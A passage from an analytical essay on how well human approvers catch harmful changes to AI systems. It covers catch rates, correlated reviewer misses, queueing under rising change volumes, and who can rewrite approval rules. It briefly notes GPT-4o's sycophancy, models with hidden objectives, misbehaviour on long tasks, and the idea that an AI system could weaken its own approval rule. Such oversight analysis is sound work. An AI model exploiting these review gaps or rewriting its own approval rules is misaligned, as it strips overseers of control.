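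Airports use this method. Their software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and displays an alert as soon as a screener finds one. Screeners who miss too many get more training. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that detection improved at airports that adopted the method. A software company could safely do the same by changing only the text of a request, as in Anthropic's experiment. No published study seems to have measured whether this makes approvers of AI actions or changes more vigilant.

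Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision strengthened the bias against reporting rare targets, probably because it mostly confirmed that nothing was there. Telling reviewers about the planted cases they missed should work better than confirming that each routine approval was correct.

Simply making people slow down has not worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including forced delays, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. False alarms also rose in their version of this method.

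#### Comprehension checks and AI critiques

Schulman's proposal for an AI system to quiz its approver remains largely untested. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, correct answers to comprehension questions rose from 57% with the simplest display to 82% with the fullest, while harmful approvals fell. The display changed both, so this doesn't show that a quiz alone would help. The closest support comes from a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which measures such as having people decide before seeing an AI's answer made them rely less on its wrong answers, though participants liked the most effective designs least.

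There is better evidence for AI-written critiques. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who read a model's critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code and found that it caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

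The person must still decide whether to believe a critique, and automation bias can affect that decision too. Li and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a warning should interrupt people and be easy to verify. A critic that points to the exact line of code and supplies a failing test would do this, but it is harder to do when the concern is a vague worry about a model's character.

### Evidence about changes to a model

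The catch rates measured so far vary widely, and none of them is for a change to a model:

| Study | What people judged | How common the problem was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shell commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with a hidden fault | One task in three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest display | An agent's requests | One in two | 45% |
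| Yan, every action approved by hand | An everyday assistant's actions | Seven in eighteen | 59.6% |

The study with the rarest problem had the lowest rate, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. But the studies also differ in their participants, their tasks and how obvious the problem was, so the table does not show that rarity caused the low rate.

Someone reviewing a change to a model may do better than any of these people, because they can take days, run tests and consult colleagues. But they may also do worse, because the harm can be harder to see. A dangerous command is visible on the screen, whereas nothing in OpenAI's reward for playfulness suggested that the model would start mentioning goblins.

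OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that people can sometimes sense a bad change without being able to prove it. Before an update, some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard evaluations and trials with users looked good. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company began to withdraw it within days. One case cannot show how often reviewers catch bad changes, and companies rarely publish cases in which a reviewer's doubts stopped a release.

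Audits of deliberately altered models offer some encouragement that people can recognise a bad change. In the one that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams found the model's hidden objective. But those teams knew they were looking for a problem, whereas an approver ordinarily expects to find none.

A company could test its approvers directly by hiding harmful edits to prompts, rewards and training data among its real proposals, with a separate safeguard to stop the harmful edits from taking effect. Anthropic's security team already plants malicious code changes to test its AI reviewers. The team could give the same changes to Anthropic's engineers, add some that alter a model's behaviour, and publish the catch rates and false alarms for both the engineers and the AI reviewers.

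## Do second and third approvers catch more?

If one approver misses most bad changes, the obvious remedy is to add another. How much that helps depends on how often the two people miss the same changes. Suppose each misses a bad change with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is r. At r = 0, one person's miss tells us nothing about the other's. At r = 1, they always miss the same changes. The chance that both miss is

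m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the chance that both people miss a problem if their misses are independent, and the second is the added chance when their misses are correlated. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the miss rate m was 0.864. Two such people would catch about 25% if their misses were independent, but only about 20% if the correlation r were 0.5.

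With three approvers, we need one more assumption. The simplest is that they all give the same answer in a share r of cases and decide independently in the rest. The chance that all n approvers miss is then r × m + (1 − r) × mⁿ, which matches the formula above when n = 2.

| One approver catches | Two, independent | Two, r = 0.5 | Three, independent | Three, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 25.4% | 19.5% | 35.5% | 24.6% |
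| 50% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% |

At r = 0.5, a third approver adds little, and three weak approvers catch slightly less than two independent ones. The money may be better spent on helping the first approver. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a short description caught 45% of harmful requests, and people who saw the best display caught 76%. Two fully independent people with the short description would have caught 70%.

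Extra approvers also refuse more good changes. If either of two people can block a change, and each independently refuses 10% of the good ones, together they refuse 19%.

### Why approvers miss the same things

Two approvers who read the same summary will both miss whatever it leaves out. People with the same training tend to look for the same faults, and someone who sees that a respected colleague has approved a change may check it less carefully. The order of the material can also matter. Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022) had 106 people review code containing two planted defects. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. Review tools usually show every reviewer the files in the same order, so a second approver may miss the same defects as the first.

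Approvers who ask the same AI assistant for advice also share its blind spots. Using different assistants helps less than one might expect. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

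Misses can be correlated even if the approvers have nothing in common, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

This effect can be strong. Suppose half of all bad changes are obvious, and any approver catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle, and any approver catches 5% of them. One approver then catches 47.5% of all bad changes. Two approvers who never speak to each other catch 54.4%, whereas the formula with r = 0 would give 72.4%. Their misses have a correlation of about 0.72 only because both find the subtle changes difficult.

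### Two people in a cockpit

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. In the experiment, 48 students flew a simple flight simulation alone and another 96 flew it in pairs. A computer announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave six recommendations that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

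Pairs missed about as many events and followed about as many wrong recommendations as individuals did. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives averages of 1.85 missed events out of six (31%) and 3.25 wrong recommendations followed out of six. If two people's misses were independent, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected such a drop.

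However, the second student, acting as co-pilot, had to work through 75 multiplication problems while watching the instruments, and only the pilot could press the buttons. An engineer who approves changes between other tasks is in a similar position, but a full-time reviewer is not. The participants were also students. A companion study with professional pilots found that errors persisted in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

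Training helped more than adding a second person did. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary instructions, although they missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling students that they must verify every recommendation nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen made a significant difference.

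### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one checker and 2.12 with two. The difference was one error in about 1,160 doses, and the researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered to patients. A later systematic review found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* notes that most studies in that review did not define an independent check or examine whether nurses had performed one.

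The main problem with adding approvers is probably that their checks aren't independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse confirms what the first has already found. It lists reasons why nurses don't follow the procedure: interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. Nearly all the mandatory double checks were primed, and they were not associated with fewer errors. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check, though a hospital's records could still show that two people had checked the drug.

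A 2018 randomised simulation by Amanda Douglass and colleagues, with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses, had more encouraging results. With a double check, 33% noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% with a single check. All noticed a wrong vial with a double check, compared with 54% with a single check. The study was small, and the difference for the wrong dose could have been due to chance, but a second check can evidently help when people carry it out.

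Evidence about checking only the riskiest drugs is much weaker. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Units where nurses double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units where they double-checked all drugs. But units with no double check did not differ clearly from units that double-checked all drugs. Staff who worry about high-risk drugs may simply report more of their errors.

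### Two readers for one X-ray

Breast screening provides better evidence for a second reader. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays separately, and a third person or a discussion settles disagreements. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts pooled the research in 2008 and estimated that this raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2% to 15%. Slightly fewer women were also called back for more tests, because the third opinion removed some false alarms.

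The gain is modest. If one reader finds 80% of cancers, an 8% improvement raises that to about 86%, whereas two readers whose misses were fully independent would find 96%. By the formula above, 86% corresponds to r = 0.6. The 80% is an assumption, and the third reader may wrongly dismiss some cancers, but the calculation suggests that even specialists who work separately miss many of the same cancers.

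Making the readers less alike is also hard. In a trial that Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published in 2016, some second readers went through each batch of X-rays in the opposite order from the first, so that the two would tire at different points. Among nearly 1.2 million women, the detection rate was 0.88% with the opposite order and 0.87% with the same order.

Software can replace some second readings. In a Swedish trial of 80,033 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to score the X-rays, then had one radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the highest-risk ones. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings. They detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard double reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

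### Reviewers of code

McIntosh and colleagues found a link between poorly attended reviews and defects, but this doesn't show that adding a reviewer prevents defects. Adam Porter and colleagues tested this more directly in the 1990s, during the development of a commercial product. They randomly assigned one, two or four experienced developers to each inspection team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. Neither the size nor the number of teams significantly changed the share of defects found, although some combinations made the inspections take much longer.

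That result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, since the experiment covered only 88 inspections. But it doesn't support requiring four signatures to improve quality. The same reviewers might catch more if each had a different task.

### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

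One risk of adding guards is that a new guard may be working for the enemy. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of ten is corrupt is nearly 10%. This matters when a single insider can do the damage. Requiring all approvers to agree avoids the problem, unless every approver also receives access to the model's weights. The problem also returns if approval from any one person on a long list is enough, because an employee could ask one approver after another. If each approver independently refuses a bad change 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of five approves it is 67%.

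Another is shirking, in which each guard relies on the others. Skitka cites an experiment with a similar effect, in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. If two approvers miss problems independently, the benefit of having a second disappears when each person's catch rate falls from 13.6% to 7%, or from 80% to 55%. If their misses are correlated, a smaller fall is enough to remove the benefit.

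Finally, people who feel protected may take more risks, which is also Green's objection to human oversight. Suppose 10% of proposed changes are harmful and one approver catches 13.6% of them. Adding a second approver whose decisions correlate with the first's (r = 0.5) raises the catch rate to 19.5%. If the team then becomes slightly more careless and 10.7% of its proposals are harmful, as many harmful changes will get through as before. With two independent approvers who each catch 80%, the harmful share would have to rise from 10% to 50% to cancel the second one's benefit.

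In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a generic security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about a common failure that affects all the guards. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but its results depend on the modeller's assumptions, so it is weak evidence of how often real security systems backfire.

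### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a faulty software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

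When the market opened, the reused setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept buying and selling. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

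A second technician would probably have caught the original mistake, since comparing eight servers is a narrow task with a clear answer, unlike judging whether a new reward will alter a model's character. But a program could have compared the code on the servers more reliably, and adding people would not have been enough on its own. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 e-mails mentioning Power Peg to a group of employees. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

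The SEC also criticised the lack of automatic limits. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced that limit. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. An enforced limit could have prevented most of the loss even if every reviewer had missed the faulty server. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC's announcement.

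### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created one of the few known arrangements in which two companies reviewed the same AI models before release. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the companies had set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review and used the process for GPT-4. In principle, this was more independent than two approvals from the same team, although both companies stood to profit from a release.

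The known problems are releases that bypassed the joint safety board and false reports of its decisions. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, summarising an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that in late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board of directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

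Microsoft's account of the Indian tests changed. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. In June 2024 it first denied to *The New York Times* that the disputed tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that some had used an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in court in May 2026 that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Hagey had described a similar episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, in which Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had given no such clearance.

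Murati now runs a competing company, and she testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns another. Musk's lawyers made Altman's credibility a central issue, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected the lawsuit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati.

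Checking the release system against a record signed by the safety board might have prevented these episodes, because nobody could then have released a model by misreporting the board's answer. A better reviewer on the board could not have prevented any of them.

### Catching mistakes and preventing abuse

A second approver can catch honest mistakes or prevent one person from abusing their power. The evidence on mistakes favours second reviewers who work separately, have time and know what to look for, as in breast screening. There is little evidence that a second signature helps catch mistakes when the signer is busy or mainly confirms the first person's decision.

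Researchers have measured the effect on abuse much less, so the case for extra approvers rests mainly on logic and examples. A rule that nobody can bypass would force someone like the xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt on their own to find an accomplice, but accomplices are not always hard to find. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 2,110 cases of workplace fraud for its 2022 report and found more than one perpetrator in 58% of them. Its members supplied the cases, so the figure may not represent all fraud, and it doesn't measure how many people decided against fraud because they would have needed help.

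An abuser may also disguise a harmful change as a routine one, as the attacker did with xz Utils. An honest but inattentive second approver could then let it through, so the protection depends on the same catch rate as for mistakes. But even a low rate may deter an abuser. Many people would not risk a 13.6% chance of discovery, about one in seven, if it meant losing their job or going to prison. That risk doesn't deter honest mistakes, because the people making them don't know there is anything to discover.

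### Making approvers independent

An organisation that wants to reduce overlap between its approvers has several options:

- Give each approver the original material, and let at least one gather evidence that the proposer did not supply.
- Assign different questions. One person could read a change to a reward while another tests the model trained on it.
- Have approvers record a decision and their reasons before they see anyone else's.
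- Choose approvers who do not report to the proposer or to each other, and who can refuse without risking their jobs.
- Use AI assistants from different developers, but do not assume that this makes their errors independent.

Hiding earlier comments also prevents reviewers from learning from them. Davide Spadini and colleagues (2020) had 85 developers review code with or without an existing comment about a bug. When the comment pointed out an unusual kind of bug, developers were more likely to find another of the same kind, and they were no worse at finding other bugs. Approvers could therefore decide separately first, then read one another's comments and review the change again.

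An organisation can measure how much its approvers overlap by planting bad changes and giving each one to two people separately. Suppose each person misses 40 of 100 planted changes. With independent misses, both would miss about 16. If both actually miss 28, then

r = (0.28 − 0.40²) / (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.5

and the pair catches 72% instead of the 84% that independence would give. The 28 changes that both missed are also the most useful ones to study, because another approver with the same training and information would probably miss many of them too.

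## What happens when changes arrive faster than people can read them

Approvers need time to review changes carefully, and AI has greatly increased the number of changes waiting for them. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main code repository in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The company does not expect the growth to slow soon.

The September figure seems to be for the busiest day. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart with model release dates added. It rises from around 1,000 changes per weekday in January to about 17,000 in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average.

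### The number of reviewers needed

Suppose a person reads every change, spends ten minutes on each and reads for eight hours a day. The number of full-time reviewers is then

2,500 × 10 / (60 × 8) ≈ 52 in May

30,000 × 10 / (60 × 8) = 625 in September

At 17,000 changes a day, 354 reviewers would be needed. Requiring two people to read each change separately would double the number of reviewers needed at every rate of change. If Anthropic had kept 52 reviewers, each change on the busiest day would have received 50 seconds of review.

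Ten minutes per review is an assumption, and many changes need less. Many also don't affect how Claude behaves, since the repository holds code for all kinds of products and research. But a reviewer has to look at a change to find out whether it affects Claude.

### Why delays grow suddenly

A team can run into trouble before the work exceeds its capacity. Take one reviewer who handles an average of six changes an hour. The simplest queueing model assumes that changes arrive at random and that the length of reviews varies randomly too. If a changes arrive per hour, the average time from a change's arrival to the reviewer's decision, in hours, is

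T = 1 / (6 − a)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 11 |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 59 |
| 6 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

An increase from 5 to 5.9 changes an hour adds 18% to the reviewer's work but makes the delay ten times as long. The reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet hour for use in a busy one, and someone who is busy 98% of the time takes a very long time to clear a backlog.

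If seven changes arrive every hour, the backlog grows by about one change an hour unless the reviewer speeds up to about eight and a half minutes per change. Reviewers under pressure will often do this, so waiting times alone can't show whether a company with no queue has plenty of reviewers or has reviewers who have stopped reading carefully.

Large groups of reviewers cope better. The 625 reviewers in the calculation above would have no slack, but a common rule of thumb is to add about the square root of that number, which brings the total to 650. In the same model, the average wait before a review starts would then be only a few seconds. This works only if any reviewer can judge any change. Perhaps only three people at a company fully understand the code that produces a model's training data, and their queue will behave much more like the one in the table.

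### What companies did about it

The Claude Code team, which works in a separate repository, has software do most of the reading and wants most changes to need at most one person. Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

That is a good result, but the total number of reversals may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the team reversed 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as many changes as before. Users are affected by the total number of faults, so a falling share protects them only if it falls by a larger factor than the volume grows.

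The record of Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, is less encouraging. The company set out in August 2025 to double its productivity within a year. According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Incidents rose too:

| Period | Incidents per quarter | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 18.5 | 1 |
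| First quarter of 2026 | 32 | 1.7 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53 | 2.9 times |

Honeycomb's volume of changes was about 2.5 times its earlier level in both quarters of 2026. After the first quarter, each change seemed to have become safer. After the second, the company concluded that incidents were growing roughly in proportion to changes. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and Honeycomb was also hiring, reorganising and starting new products. It had no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits this to precautions such as limited permissions and switches for turning features off. But the extra incidents strained the teams that handled them.

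Honeycomb's engineers also began supervising the work less closely. Between January and March 2026, the number of people using Claude Code each month rose only from 59 to 64, but the average number of sessions per person rose from 21 to 70. Honeycomb attributes the jump mainly to a better model, which engineers trusted enough to stop watching each step. In April, Honeycomb added an agent that writes changes for assigned tasks with nobody supervising the coding. That agent accounted for 3 merges in April and 70 in four weeks of June. A person still reviews its work, and that is now the main point at which a human sees it.

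Amazon, by contrast, reportedly added approvals. In March 2026 its shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours, and the company blamed a faulty software release. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Dave Treadwell, who runs the retail site's technology, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Fortune (2026) described the requirement as one of several extra safeguards.

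Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty code written by AI. Amazon does not appear to have published figures showing whether the sign-off rule reduced outages.

A rule like Amazon's has two practical weaknesses. The first is that senior engineers have limited time. If six colleagues each submit six changes a day, a senior engineer who spends ten minutes on each needs six hours a day to read them, or twelve if AI doubles their output. The second is that the rule depends on knowing which changes are AI-assisted. One of Honeycomb's heaviest users of Claude Code had no changes labeled as AI-assisted, because a setting had turned the label off. Where the labels worked, they covered at least 82.6% of Honeycomb's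 new lines of code in June, so the rule would apply to nearly everything there.

### What a reversal rate can miss

A team reverses a change only if somebody notices harm, traces it to that change and decides that removing it is the best repair. When harm is slow or hidden, one of these steps fails. A security hole does no visible damage until an attacker uses it, and a secret loyalty would be designed to stay hidden. An engineer may also repair a fault with a new change, which doesn't count as a reversal. After a few months, so many later changes may depend on the faulty one that nobody can simply remove it.

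The mix of changes also affects the share that is reversed. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverses 20 of them, or 2%. Agents then add 1,200 trivial changes, of which the team reverses 6. The share falls to 26 out of 2,200, or 1.2%, a drop of about 41%, even though the original kinds of change are as faulty as before. A team can check for this by comparing similar changes, such as edits to system prompts in June and in September. It should also track both groups for the same number of weeks after merging, since recent changes have had less time to cause trouble.

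Wang points out that review is also meant to spread understanding of the code through the team, which reversal rates do not measure. If that understanding fades, people will be slower to diagnose the next serious fault and worse at judging the changes that still reach them.

### Longer tasks behind each approval

Counting changes understates the growth, because each change can also contain more work. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which it calls the model's "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model is likely to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,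 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The same paper found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so more than three working days of skilled work could reach an approver within one day. If the approver spends ten minutes reviewing it, each minute covers 162 minutes of expert work, compared with six minutes for a one-hour task. The model also fails half the time on tasks of this length, so the approver has many failures to catch.

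The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared measurements like METR's with data OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. An estimate based on METR's trend gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group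 Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

These results don't make approval easier. When agents attempt long tasks, each approval covers more work, and that work contains more faults if the agents often fail. Companies could avoid both problems by assigning only short tasks, but that would remove much of the reason for using agents.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that steps that look acceptable one by one can add up to an outcome nobody would approve, so approving each step separately doesn't protect against everything a long task might do. Approving only the initial plan is also risky, because OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. By the end, the conditions of the approval may have less influence on the model.

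OpenAI reached these conclusions from limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. Its earlier tests had missed some of the model's unwanted behaviour, so it suspended access, trained the model to follow instructions for longer and added a monitor that tracks the whole run. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Under this arrangement, a person makes far fewer decisions and sees more of the history for each one, but depends on the monitor to know when to look.

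### Air defence, where seconds matter

Air-defence crews have faced this problem for decades. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles, classifies them and can fire by itself, because an incoming ballistic missile may leave the crew no time to discuss what to do. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought the aircraft would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change and the system would then have classified it differently.

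On 2 April a battery shot down an American F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes how the crew saw what seemed to be an incoming missile and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. By approving a change in the launchers' status, the officer had unintentionally given the system permission to fire.

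In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that allied aircraft had made about 41,000 flights during the operation and that some 60 Patriot units could have observed many of them. At that scale, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more control, with better displays and training to support it. A company that merges 30,000 changes a day has a similar problem with rare errors, whether people or software approve the changes.

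Reviewers of AI changes have an important advantage over a Patriot crew, which must decide before a missile arrives. Almost any change to an AI system can wait an hour, and most can wait a week. The main exceptions are repairs during an attack or a serious failure. Companies release changes too fast for careful reading because delay loses them money or a lead over their rivals. That may be a good reason to rush a new button but a poor reason to rush a change to how the model is monitored.

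### Reading changes in batches or samples

Reviewers can save time by reading related changes in batches, because they need the background only once. They can also see what individually harmless changes do in combination. If 52 reviewers split 30,000 changes and each worked eight hours, they would have about 42 minutes for each batch of 50.

What the reviewer gives up is fine control. If 1% of changes are harmful, independently of one another, the chance that a batch of 50 contains at least one is

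1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

When a batch contains one bad change among many good ones, a reviewer who rejects the whole batch delays the good changes, and one who skims it is likely to let the bad one through. If the bad change causes a visible failure, engineers can find it quickly by switching off half the batch at a time. This takes about six tests for 50 changes, but it doesn't work for a harm that no test reveals.

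Sampling needs far fewer reviewers. Reading a random 2% of 30,000 daily changes means reading 600 a day, which takes about 13 full-time reviewers. If the reviewers are good, the company can use the sample to estimate how often its automated checks fail. Suppose they never miss anything and find no harmful change among the 600. The company can then be about 95% confident that the harmful share is below 3/600, or 0.5%, but there could still be up to 150 harmful changes a day. If reviewers catch only half of the harmful changes they see, that limit doubles to 300.

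Reading a 2% sample gives very little protection against any particular change, because people never read the other 98%. Sampling suits common, moderate faults, where the company can learn from those it finds and improve its checks. For changes that could do irreversible damage, 2% is far too low, so supporters of risk tiers want people to read all such changes.

### Waiting and undoing

Under a rule of delay by default, each change waits for a fixed time before it takes effect. The rule can treat silence in either of two ways:

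- The change goes ahead unless someone objects. Work keeps moving, but a change that nobody read takes effect just like one that everybody liked.
- The change lapses unless someone approves it. Unread changes do no harm, but most changes will lapse if there are too few reviewers.

Delaying each change gives people more time to review it, but fifty-two reviewers can still do only about 417 hours of reading a day. The delay is useful if the company learns something during it, for example by running longer tests or letting its own staff use the new version. A three-day wait at 30,000 changes a day also leaves 90,000 changes pending. Many will depend on one another, so rejecting an old one may mean redoing several newer ones. Any exception for urgent repairs will tempt people in a hurry to describe their changes as urgent.

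Honeycomb relies more on making changes easy to undo. It now aims to keep each incident easy to contain rather than to hold the number of incidents steady. A faulty change that reaches 1% of users and is undone after a day does roughly a hundredth of the damage it would have done that day if everyone had received it. The company accepts that some users will suffer from faults that a slower review might have caught.

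A small release can also fail to reveal a rare problem. Suppose a product has 100,000 users and a change seriously harms one in 10,000. A trial with 1% of users, or 1,000 people, has only about a 10% chance of including anyone who is harmed. Once everyone has the change, it will harm about ten people. Actions that cannot be reversed still need to be checked beforehand.

### Speed limits

The remaining remedy is to slow the arrival of changes. A company could let its agents submit a new change only when the review queue has room. With 52 reviewers spending ten minutes on each change, that would limit Anthropic to about 2,500 changes a day. Reviewers could read every change properly, but the company would merge less than a tenth of what it merged on its busiest day. Few companies would accept that limit alone while their rivals moved faster, and pauses in AI development face the same problem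 on a larger scale.

A temporary stop has less effect than a lasting limit. Honeycomb froze merges around two events in May 2026, and its average fell from 47.9 merges per weekday in April to 36.0 in May. In June the average recovered to 41.9, and the busiest day matched April's peak. Honeycomb didn't intend the freezes as a safety measure, but they show how quickly volume returns when nothing else changes. If engineers and agents keep working during a freeze, reviewers may face all the accumulated changes at once when it ends.

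A narrower limit would slow work less. A company could cap changes to training data, permissions and monitoring at the amount qualified people can read, and leave other changes uncapped. It should set the cap in reading time, because a cap on the number of changes would encourage people and agents to make each one bigger.

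## Who can change or remove the approval rule?

An approval rule protects people only if those it binds cannot rewrite it. Suppose three of five approvers must agree before a company retrains its model, but one administrator can edit the list of approvers. The administrator can add three accounts of their own to the list and then approve any change alone. In general, if a change needs m approvals and altering the rule needs r, an abuser has to win over only m or r people, whichever is fewer. This gap is common. By default, for example, GitHub lets a project's administrators bypass required reviews.

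The AI system, the company that develops it and the government that regulates the company could each weaken the rule in this way.

### An authority that the update cannot reach

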